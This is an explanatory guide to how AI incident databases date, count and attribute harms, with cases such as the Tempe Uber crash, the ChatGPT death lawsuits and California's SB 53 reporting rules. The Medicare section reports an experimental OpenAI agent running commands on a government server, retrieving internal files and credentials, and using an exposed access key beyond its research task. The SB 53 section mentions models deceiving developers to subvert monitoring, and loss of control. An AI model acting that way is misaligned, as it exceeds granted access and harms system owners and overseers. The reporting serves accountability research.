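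3. The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series, such as the first transaction in a fraud.
4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, if nobody can establish when the underlying event happened.
5. The date of the first public report of the harm.
6. The publication date of the baseline report, the source that establishes the record.

The last two dates can differ because the baseline report may not be the earliest source. Steps 1 to 3 date the harm, while steps 4 to 6 date when somebody complained about it, investigated it or wrote about it.

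Editors still have to decide what the harmful event was. In a voice-cloning scam, the incident may begin when the scammer uses the fake voice on a victim, even if the money is transferred days later. For a court filing with invented citations, the date is the day the lawyer filed it. In a class action over discriminatory pricing, editors use the date of the earliest documented transaction rather than the day the plaintiffs sued. The guide advises editors to keep in their research notes the sentence that supports a date. A document stating that a lawyer filed the defective motion on 9 April 2026 is better evidence than a news article published later that month.

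A single date simplifies long episodes. A discriminatory system that ran from 2022 to 2025 would normally count as an incident of 2022, even if most of its victims came later. The database also gives a precise day when the evidence is vague. The phishing campaign with 270,000 emails ran during 2025, but its record is dated 17 November 2025, which is probably a fallback, perhaps the day the campaign became public. The guide asks editors to explain in a note when they use a lawsuit or recall date, but most notes on chronology are optional, so readers can't always tell which step produced the date.

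Other databases may date the same case differently. In 2025, academics reportedly found invented references and a misattributed legal quotation in a $439,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 22 August 2025. The OECD's entry, *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), is dated 5 October 2025 because it is about the refund.

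Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the refund is a response to an existing incident. The OECD's software has a four-day limit on adding articles, so it could not attach October's news to an event from August. A researcher who matched the two databases by date would miss that they describe the same affair, and a count by quarter would place it in the third quarter in the AI Incident Database and the fourth in the OECD's. Even the August date may not be the date of the harm, because Deloitte must have delivered the report before the academics could find its errors.

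### Dating the Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Researchers use the site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to obtain aggregate figures. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on the site's server, retrieved internal files and wrote files there. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

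Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the public learned of the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to reporters in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

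The table shows which record would use each date. The entries for AIAAIC and the OECD monitor are inferences from how those collections work.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where the date would matter |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent entered the portal | The AI Incident Database; possibly AIAAIC, which asks when an event happened or escalated |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documented the breach | A legal deadline that runs from discovery |
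| 10 September | OpenAI notified Services Australia | A check on whether the company met such a deadline |
| 23–24 September | Albanese disclosed the breach | The OECD monitor, which works from recent news; possibly AIAAIC, as the date of escalation |

The AI Incident Database lists the breach as incident 1707, with OpenAI as both developer and deployer. It dates the breach to 18 June rather than to publication in September. One version of the page shows five source reports and another shows six, but both give the same date.

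Even this date depends on the time zone. Information Age puts the breach at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States and in Coordinated Universal Time. The guide's six steps do not mention time zones. A difference of one day rarely matters, but it could move an event into another year, and software that looks for exact matches might treat two records of the same event as separate events.

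#### Why legal deadlines usually start at discovery

Laws that require incident reports usually count the deadline from the day a company discovers an event or becomes aware of it, because a deadline counted from the event itself could pass before the company knows about it. Under a hypothetical 15-day rule, a deadline counted from the Medicare breach on 18 June would have passed on 3 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI's documented discovery on 12 August. A deadline counted from the discovery would have been 27 August, and OpenAI's email would have been two weeks late.

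But counting from discovery gives a company some control over when the clock starts. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A company that never conducts such a review may never start the clock. Lawmakers could instead count from the day a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident, but regulators and companies would then have to argue over how much monitoring is reasonable.

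A short deadline also means that companies report before they know everything. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI's own notice was unreliable even though the company had waited to send it. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but in the later statement relayed by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. A notification date therefore shows when an authority first heard of an event, and the authority may need further notices to find out what happened.

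#### One breach or several

OpenAI's review found activity involving four Australian agencies. Besides the Medicare site, OpenAI's models used a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, which returned configuration data and operational logs. The agents also found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in Victoria. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they retrieved statistics that appear to have been public and failed in separate attempts to get around access controls.

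The boundary of the incident became less clear as OpenAI released more information. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, at first described the contacts with the other three agencies as normal and limited to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's fuller statement a few days later made that description harder to defend, particularly for the access key in Victoria, although OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the information there should have been accessible. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) refers to "incidents" in its page description and "this incident" in a section heading.

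Atherton and McGregor's rules could support more than one answer. The failed attempt on the health institute's data seems to belong to the Medicare breach, because the same agent made it shortly before moving to the Medicare site. The query in Victoria might be a separate incident if someone could show that it caused harm. It might instead be a variant if the same model was involved, although an exposed key and a flaw that lets outsiders run commands are rather different causes. The New South Wales case looks weakest, because the tool is public and gives browsers the credentials they use to request data.

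The evidence for treating all four as a campaign is weak. The models were working on research questions, and nobody has described a common plan against Australian agencies. On present evidence, one record for the Medicare breach is therefore sensible, perhaps with a second for Victoria if an investigation finds that the access was unauthorised and harmful. Press stories about breaches of "several" government websites fit either count.

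### What reporting lag does to a trend

*Reporting lag* is the time between an event and its appearance in a record. For the Medicare breach it was almost 14 weeks at minimum, because the public did not hear about it until late September. The Straits Times reported that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If the review finds other breaches and OpenAI discloses them, the AI Incident Database would date them to when they happened, so its counts for 2025 and early 2026 could still rise.

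Lag can create a trend where none exists. Suppose that exactly 100 incidents happen every year, and that all of them happen on 1 January to keep the arithmetic simple. The database documents 60 of them within one year, 80 within two years and 90 within three. These numbers are invented. A database that starts in year 1 would look like this at the end of year 3:

| Year of the event | Entered in year 1 | Entered in year 2 | Entered in year 3 | Total by event year |
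|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Year 1 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Year 2 | – | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Year 3 | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| **Total by entry year** | **60** | **80** | **90** | **230** |

The same 230 records can make AI seem to be getting safer or more dangerous, even though the true number of incidents never changed. Charted by the year of the event, the records fall from 90 to 80 to 60, but charted by the year they were entered, they rise from 60 to 80 to 90.

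As the database ages, the apparent rise in the count by entry year stops, but the drop at the end of the count by event year remains. If the database adds no incident more than three years after it happened, the count by entry year stays at 90 from year 3 onwards, because each year brings in 60 new incidents, 20 from the year before and 10 from the year before that. The count by event year would be 90, 90, 80 and 60 after year 4, and a year later the same drop would have moved along by one year.

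If researchers knew the lag exactly, they could correct for it by dividing 60 by 0.6, 80 by 0.8 and 90 by 0.9, which gives 100 each time. With real data they could at best estimate how many incidents will eventually be documented, which is 90 in this example, because the database contains no information about the ten that never reach it.

A simpler remedy is to allow every incident the same amount of time to be documented. If researchers count only the incidents documented within 12 months of happening, they get 60 for each year, which correctly shows no trend. This requires the event date and entry date of every record, and it works only if the lag between the two dates stays the same from year to year. If editors worked faster or companies disclosed events sooner, the 12-month count would rise even though the number of incidents stayed at 100 a year.

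## How a harm is tied to a system, its developer and its deployer

To tie a harm to an AI system and to the people who made and used it, editors have to determine whether AI was involved, whether it contributed to the harm, and who is responsible. A headline saying that a company's chatbot killed someone implies an answer to all three questions, but each needs different evidence.

Suppose a man gets a phone call in his daughter's voice and sends money to a scammer. An analysis of the recording might show that software produced the voice. Whether the software contributed to his loss depends on whether he would have paid without hearing that voice. Analyzing the recording can't settle whether the software's developer should have prevented the scam, which is a question of law and ethics.

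The AI Incident Database deals with the first two questions and leaves the third open. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that calling a system "implicated" doesn't mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

### The but-for test

Editors use a *but-for test* to decide whether to accept that a system played a causal role in a harm. They ask whether that specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

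A harm can be tied to an AI system that was not its main cause. The system may have contributed through a wrong output, a missed detection, a harmful recommendation, an automated decision or an action it was authorized to take. Malicious use also counts, even if the tool worked as its developer intended.

The result depends on how narrowly the editor describes the harm. The man might have lost money to an ordinary sob story, but he could hardly have lost it to a call in his daughter's voice without voice cloning. The words "in much the same way" favour the narrower description, so most malicious uses of AI will easily pass the test.

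Passing the test is also weak evidence of how much AI mattered, because every harm has many but-for causes, such as the telephone in the scam.

### Where the but-for test fails

Atherton and McGregor call the but-for question "usually sufficient", and the exceptions are important.

One exception is a harm with several sufficient causes. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if either its credit model or its human underwriter objects, and in one case both do. The bank would still have refused the loan if only one had objected, so under the test neither the model nor the underwriter caused the refusal. An editor could instead use the guide's broader definition, under which a system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events. The model arguably did, because its objection alone was enough for the bank to refuse the loan.

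Omissions are difficult because the test compares what happened with what would have happened without the system. If a hospital's warning software misses a patient's infection, the nurses might have missed it without the software too, or they might have checked the patient more often because they had no software to rely on. The guide counts omissions and missed detections as ways AI can be implicated, so it makes more sense to compare the software with a version that worked properly. The editor then has to decide what users could reasonably expect of the software, which may not be clear from the sources.

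The test also misses harms that show up only in statistics. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users of a website develop an eating disorder each year, and that a new recommendation system raises this to 12. The system adds two cases per 1,000 users, but nobody can tell which two. For any one of the 12, the chance that the system made the difference is 2 in 12, about 17%. If "probably" means more likely than not, none of the 12 cases passes the test. On a website with a million users, the system would harm 2,000 people a year, and none of those cases would count as an incident.

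More generally, if the system multiplies the rate of a harm by *R*, the chance that it caused any given case is (*R* − 1)/*R*. This exceeds one half only if the system more than doubles the rate. The formula assumes that the system only adds cases and that nothing distinguishes the added cases from the others.

Relaxing the test would not solve the problem, because admitting all 12 cases would blame the system for ten it didn't cause. The guide recommends filing such evidence as an issue. This is defensible for an archive of events, but the incident collection then largely leaves out a type of harm that widely used products could well produce.

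### The four attribution fields

Once editors have accepted an event, they use four fields to record who and what was involved. The table applies the guide's rules to the bankruptcy motion with AI-generated legal errors that Sullivan & Cromwell filed, assuming that no source names the tool.

| Field | What belongs there | The bankruptcy motion |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Who made or supplied the system | "Generative AI developers", with no company named |
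| Alleged deployer | Who used or operated it | Sullivan & Cromwell; "law firms" |
| Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties | The people, institutions or interests that suffered, or nearly did | The bankruptcy court; the parties to the case |
| Implicated systems | The technology involved | "Generative AI systems"; "AI-assisted legal drafting systems" |

Editors pair a specific name with a general class where they can. People interested in Sullivan & Cromwell, or in law firms generally, can then find the same record. For victims, editors put the class first and leave out a private person's name unless it helps readers understand the event, for example because that person has publicly brought a lawsuit.

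All four fields draw on one shared list of names, so it is easy to enter a name in the wrong field. ChatGPT belongs under implicated systems and OpenAI under developers. A social network that carried a deepfake is also listed as an implicated system, but it is listed as a deployer only if it operated the AI itself. Without that rule, the largest social networks would appear as deployers in thousands of scams run by other people.

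#### Why editors may not guess the developer

The guide lets editors name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other company as a system's developer only if a source establishes it. They may not infer it from the system's visual style, a law firm's client list or the company's market share.

Guessing from market share, the most tempting of these clues, would distort incident counts even though the guesses would often be right. If one company supplied 70% of chatbots (an invented figure) and all chatbots failed equally often, an editor who always named that company would be right about 70% of the time. But every wrong guess would add another company's incident to the market leader's total. Researchers couldn't use those totals to learn whether the leader's products failed unusually often, because the totals would reflect only the editors' assumption about its market share.

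The same caution applies to descriptions of the technology. Editors may write "voice cloning" only if a source establishes that somebody imitated a particular voice. A deepfake detector's result may not be enough to call a video AI-generated, and a manufacturer's marketing is not enough to establish whether a car drives itself or only assists the driver. The language or location of the accounts in an influence campaign does not prove that a government controls them.

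Because of this caution, developers whose tools leave no visible trace will appear in fewer records than they should. Scammers rarely disclose which voice generator they used, while a chatbot's name usually appears in the user's own records. Editors can add a developer's name when it becomes known, as when OpenAI turned out to be the source of the attack on Hugging Face, but many scams will never be traced to a developer.

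### When "allegedly" gives way to a plain statement

The word "alleged" stays in the field names however strong the evidence becomes, but the wording of titles and descriptions changes as the evidence gets stronger. The table shows these changes for an invented lender whose AI model turned down older applicants.

| What has happened | How an editor could describe it |
|---|---|
| The applicants sue | The lender's model allegedly rejected applicants because of their age |
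| The lender admits the rejections but denies that age was the reason | The lender's model rejected the applicants, allegedly because of their age |
| A regulator formally finds discrimination | The regulator found that the lender's model had discriminated by age |
| The lender instead settles without admitting wrongdoing | The lender settled claims that its model had allegedly discriminated by age |

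Editors should treat an apology as cautiously as a partial admission, since a company can regret an outcome without accepting every claim about how it happened. Atherton and McGregor recommend naming the regulator or court behind an official finding where that is useful, which lets readers look up the decision.

A settlement without admission doesn't change the wording, because it ends the dispute before anyone has ruled on the evidence. The lender may have paid because it expected to lose, or because a trial would have cost more than the settlement. Editors can state the payment as fact, but they can't infer from it why the lender paid.

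The word "allegedly" often reflects how a dispute ended more than how strong the evidence was. It stays indefinitely on a well-documented claim that the parties settle, but may be removed from a weaker claim because a regulator happened to investigate. Researchers who excluded every incident described as alleged would mostly be selecting incidents that had received official attention.

### The Tempe crash

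On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, which was in control at the time. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had much better evidence than the editors of an incident database normally get, including the system's logs, video from inside the car and records of what the operator had streamed on her phone. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds before impact. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a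 vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system also stopped using the object's earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

The system detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The system delayed braking for a second, then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

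The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been monitoring a tablet that displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. But the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed she had been streaming a television show. Without those records, an incident database might have had only her account.

#### How the NTSB divided the causes

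The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors:

- **Uber:** inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.
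- **The pedestrian:** crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- **Arizona's transport department:** insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

This list omits the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. Investigators treated that failure as a limitation Uber should have planned for, since an experimental system can be expected to fail. Uber had instead removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely used its video recordings to check on the one who remained. Someone who read only the probable cause could mistake the Tempe crash for an ordinary case of distracted driving.

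Under the but-for test, the AI was clearly a cause of the crash, but so were several other factors. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Volvo's own emergency braking might have done so too, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

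The database's four fields can record only part of this. Uber would be listed as both developer and deployer, and the operator could be listed as a second deployer because she was operating the system. No field covers a regulator that failed to supervise the tests or a safety feature that somebody had turned off.

Even the NTSB's findings do not determine who was legally responsible. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages arising from an accident. Most incidents have no such investigation, and when companies file the crash reports that US rules require, generally no one has yet established a cause.

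### The ChatGPT death suits

In the lawsuits over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, the parties do not dispute that AI was involved, but they disagree about whether it contributed to the deaths and who is responsible.

The best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict products liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless.

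Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports both sides' claims. The teen, Adam, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. They accuse OpenAI of selling a defective product, putting profits before children's safety and failing to warn parents of known dangers.

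OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Its defence includes these points:

- He misused the product, because its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm.
- He told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, years before he used it.
- He also told it that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, and that a higher dose of medication had worsened his depression.
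- The parents' complaint quotes his conversations selectively.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's argument about Adam's history concerns whether he would have died without ChatGPT, while its argument about the terms of service concerns who is responsible if ChatGPT contributed. Breaking the terms would not show that the chatbot had no effect on him. Neither does his history, because someone can live with suicidal thoughts for years and still be pushed further by a conversation. But even a transcript full of harmful replies could not prove what he would have done without them. The conversations cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders depend largely on what each side has chosen to describe.

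Under the guide, anyone who intentionally uses a system can be its deployer. Read literally, that could include Adam. The label assigns no fault, but applying it to him would look like support for OpenAI's argument that he misused the product. It would be better to list OpenAI as the deployer, since it operated the service, and Adam as the person harmed.

#### Other cases

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Because this part of their case concerns a failure to act, the relevant comparison is with a version of ChatGPT that would have alerted someone. The family also says that police investigators identified prolonged AI-generated discussions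 of philosophy as a contributing factor. That would be important evidence, but an editor should attribute the claim to the family until the police findings are public.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths. Adams's estate sued in state court, and about three weeks later Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Soelberg, the killer in the state case, therefore appears in the federal case as a victim of the chatbot.

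#### Where the litigation stands

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the state cases be coordinated, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. One court in San Francisco will handle the pretrial proceedings because the cases share questions of law and fact, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

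By late July, the litigation had grown to about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs on 4 August. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits on 16 October, including the Habib family's.

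None of these steps decided whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The cases were coordinated because they raise similar questions, but the answers may differ from one person to the next. The number of lawsuits also doesn't match the number of deaths, because some plaintiffs are suing over their own mental health and Soelberg's case produced two lawsuits. On this evidence, the incident records should include the word "allegedly".

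### How CSET codes harm and its link to AI

The basic incident record has no field for how strongly a system is linked to a harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a coding scheme that has one. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and their work then goes through peer review and random quality checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

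For tangible harm, meaning loss, damage or injury, the annotators answer four questions separately:

1. Did tangible harm occur, or was there a risk of it, whether or not AI was involved?
2. Was an AI system involved? "Maybe" is for cases where it is hard to tell AI from simpler automation.
3. Can the technology be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome? The answer is yes, no or maybe.
4. Is there a specific victim whom someone could in principle identify, even if no source does?

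They combine the answers into an overall level of AI harm. On the evidence above, Tempe would get a yes to all four questions. *Raine* would get a yes to the first, second and fourth, but probably a "maybe" to the third. These answers give a researcher more information than the word "allegedly" in a title.

For the third question, CSET's annotators ask whether the harm *may* not have occurred if the technology had acted differently, while the database's editors, applying the but-for test, ask whether it *probably* would not have occurred without the technology. CSET's version handles omissions better because it compares the system with one that behaved differently. "May" is easier to satisfy than "probably", but CSET also requires a direct link, so an incident could pass one test and fail the other.

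CSET codes some intangible harms separately, such as violations of civil rights or unequal treatment. The victim of these harms can be a describable group, such as the users of one social network, instead of a specific person. This partly addresses the problem of statistical harm, because annotators can record that a group was harmed without working out which members were. They must still link the harm to the technology, and they may mark discrimination only on clear evidence, not because they expect it.

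The scheme also has three levels of autonomy. At the first, a system operates without human oversight. At the second, a person can watch the system and override its decisions. At the third, the system only provides information to a person who decides. The Tempe car belongs at the second level even though its operator was watching television, so its code describes the intended oversight better than the actual oversight.

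Even careful annotators cannot record facts that the sources leave out. For example, CSET expects that annotators will often have to enter "unclear" for the system's technical methods.

### Who responds after an incident

CSET's scheme does not assign blame either. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied responsibility by looking at who responded publicly after an incident. They downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it had 962 incidents and 4,743 source reports. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and by who was harmed. They then read the 638 source reports attached to the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a response, and compared similar incidents with and without a response.

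Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, and they were the same organisation in almost 45%. Neither was known in 9.4%, and 80% of these incidents involved deepfakes. Large technology companies were the developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, but the share was 68% when one organisation filled both roles.

When editors began tagging responses in 2023, they defined a response as an official public statement by the developer or deployer. Only five of the 163 source reports they had tagged met that definition. Many of the others covered reactions by victims, parents or politicians, and some contained statements that companies had made to journalists or regulators, often to blame someone else. When the developer and deployer are separate, each can blame the other. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors'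 names, said that another company had supplied them. The developer of an algorithm for predicting sepsis, which made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, pointed out that its customers could adjust it.

Richards and colleagues claim that having an identifiable responsible party is not associated with better accountability. Incidents with the same developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents where neither party was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. These shares correspond to responses in about 16 of 430 incidents in the first group (4%) and about 14 of 90 in the second (15%).

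This comparison is weaker than it looks. When nobody knows the developer or deployer, any response must come from someone else, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. In one such case, fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school led parents to organise and legislators to propose new laws, although the police had not recovered any images. The figures therefore compare companies' statements in one group with public outcry in the other. They suggest that anonymous deepfakes provoke demands for action, but they are not evidence that naming a company makes it less likely to respond. A response may also be missing only because no editor found and tagged it.

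There is even less evidence on victims. Richards and colleagues suggest that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users. Their example is Microsoft, which launched an official inquiry within a month of harming an organisation but published a blog post after its chatbot Tay produced racist messages. They call this evidence tentative, which seems right given how few cases they compare.

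They also found no response from a large technology company when another business had deployed the company's language model. They think this arrangement may reduce the pressure on developers. That is plausible, since customers usually complain to the business they dealt with.

Anyone repeating the study would have to allow for changes in how editors fill in the fields. Richards and colleagues counted a label such as "unknown hacker" as an unknown deployer. Under the current guide, editors should replace such labels with an informative class, like "scammers", where the sources support one. A researcher who counted every filled-in field as a known deployer would therefore find fewer incidents with unknown deployers than in 2025, even if no more deployers had been identified.

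## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

The laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report an event only if it involves a very large model and fits one of four narrow descriptions, most of which require at least an injury. They cover almost no events like a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension, both of which the AI Incident Database can accept as incidents. The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm and system, but its reporting duty for high-risk systems has been postponed.

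### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *foundation model* as one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can become a frontier model after its first release. For example, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model.

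A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use the threshold amount of computing power. It must use or intend to use that amount itself, so a business that lightly adapts another developer's frontier model is probably not covered. A bank that only runs a chatbot built on one is not covered either. Most organisations that the AI Incident Database would list as deployers therefore have no duty to report under SB 53.

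Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only *large* ones can be fined for failing to, by up to $1 million per violation. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and illegally fail to report an incident without risking this fine. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

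Developers of smaller foundation models may report incidents too. The law encourages this but does not require it.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A *catastrophic risk* materialises and causes harm.
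- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. Legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories to events that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

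#### Access to model weights

*Model weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers must report a theft of the weights only if it results in death or injury, however valuable or dangerous the model is. A single minor injury is enough, because the law doesn't specify how serious the injury must be.

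This makes the duty hard to apply to theft. A thief would have to run the stolen model, and perhaps adapt it, before anyone got hurt. That could take months, and the developer might never learn that its model had contributed to the harm. Tampering is easier to trace. If a saboteur altered a model that a hospital was using and a patient then received a dangerous dose, the developer could compare the altered weights with the originals.

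The whistleblower protections that the same bill added to California's Labor Code use a broader version of this category. That version covers any foundation model and counts property damage or loss as well as injury. It helps determine which employees the law protects, since they must be responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not extend the duty to report. An engineer who guards weights against commercial theft is probably protected, even though her employer would not have to report the theft.

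#### Harm from a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to mass harm in a single incident. Mass harm means that more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or that property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

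- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so an attack that kills 30 and seriously injures 21 passes it. Harm to people and financial damage are not added together, so 40 deaths and $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold. The Assembly committee's summary uses the phrase "more than 50 deaths", which is less precise than the law because serious injuries also count.

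Property can be intangible, so destroyed data or stolen cryptocurrency might qualify, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. Without that exclusion, a cyberattack that did $100 million of damage could have met the law's damage threshold just because the company's share price fell.

SB 53 has no rules for deciding which harms belong to a "single incident", although the AI Incident Database does. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, these would hardly be one incident. But if an AI agent emptied 1,000 bank accounts holding $2 million each, the thefts could count as one incident with a $2 billion loss or as 1,000 incidents with a $2 million loss each.

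It is also unclear whether the harm itself must pass the threshold. If a model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, and three people die, someone could argue that the risk materialised on a smaller scale. Arnold and Llerena take the category to require the mass harm itself, which seems the more natural reading, though a cautious developer might report the deaths anyway. Because the definition includes the word "foreseeable", it might also exclude a kind of disaster that nobody could have expected.

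The California Legislature excluded some risks altogether:

- Information that a model provides does not count if people can already find it, in much the same form, somewhere other than in a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook's description of a toxin is excluded. A model that repeats what only a rival's chatbot would say is not.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.
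- Harm that a model causes in combination with other software does not count unless the model materially contributed to it.

These exclusions are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so they don't apply to the categories for weights and loss of control. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model and lost control of it, and this injured one person, the developer would apparently still have to report the incident, unless its contract with the agency strictly conflicted with the law.

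#### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define *loss of control*. The clearest example would be an agent that keeps operating machinery after its operators tell it to stop. If this injures even one person, the developer must report the incident.

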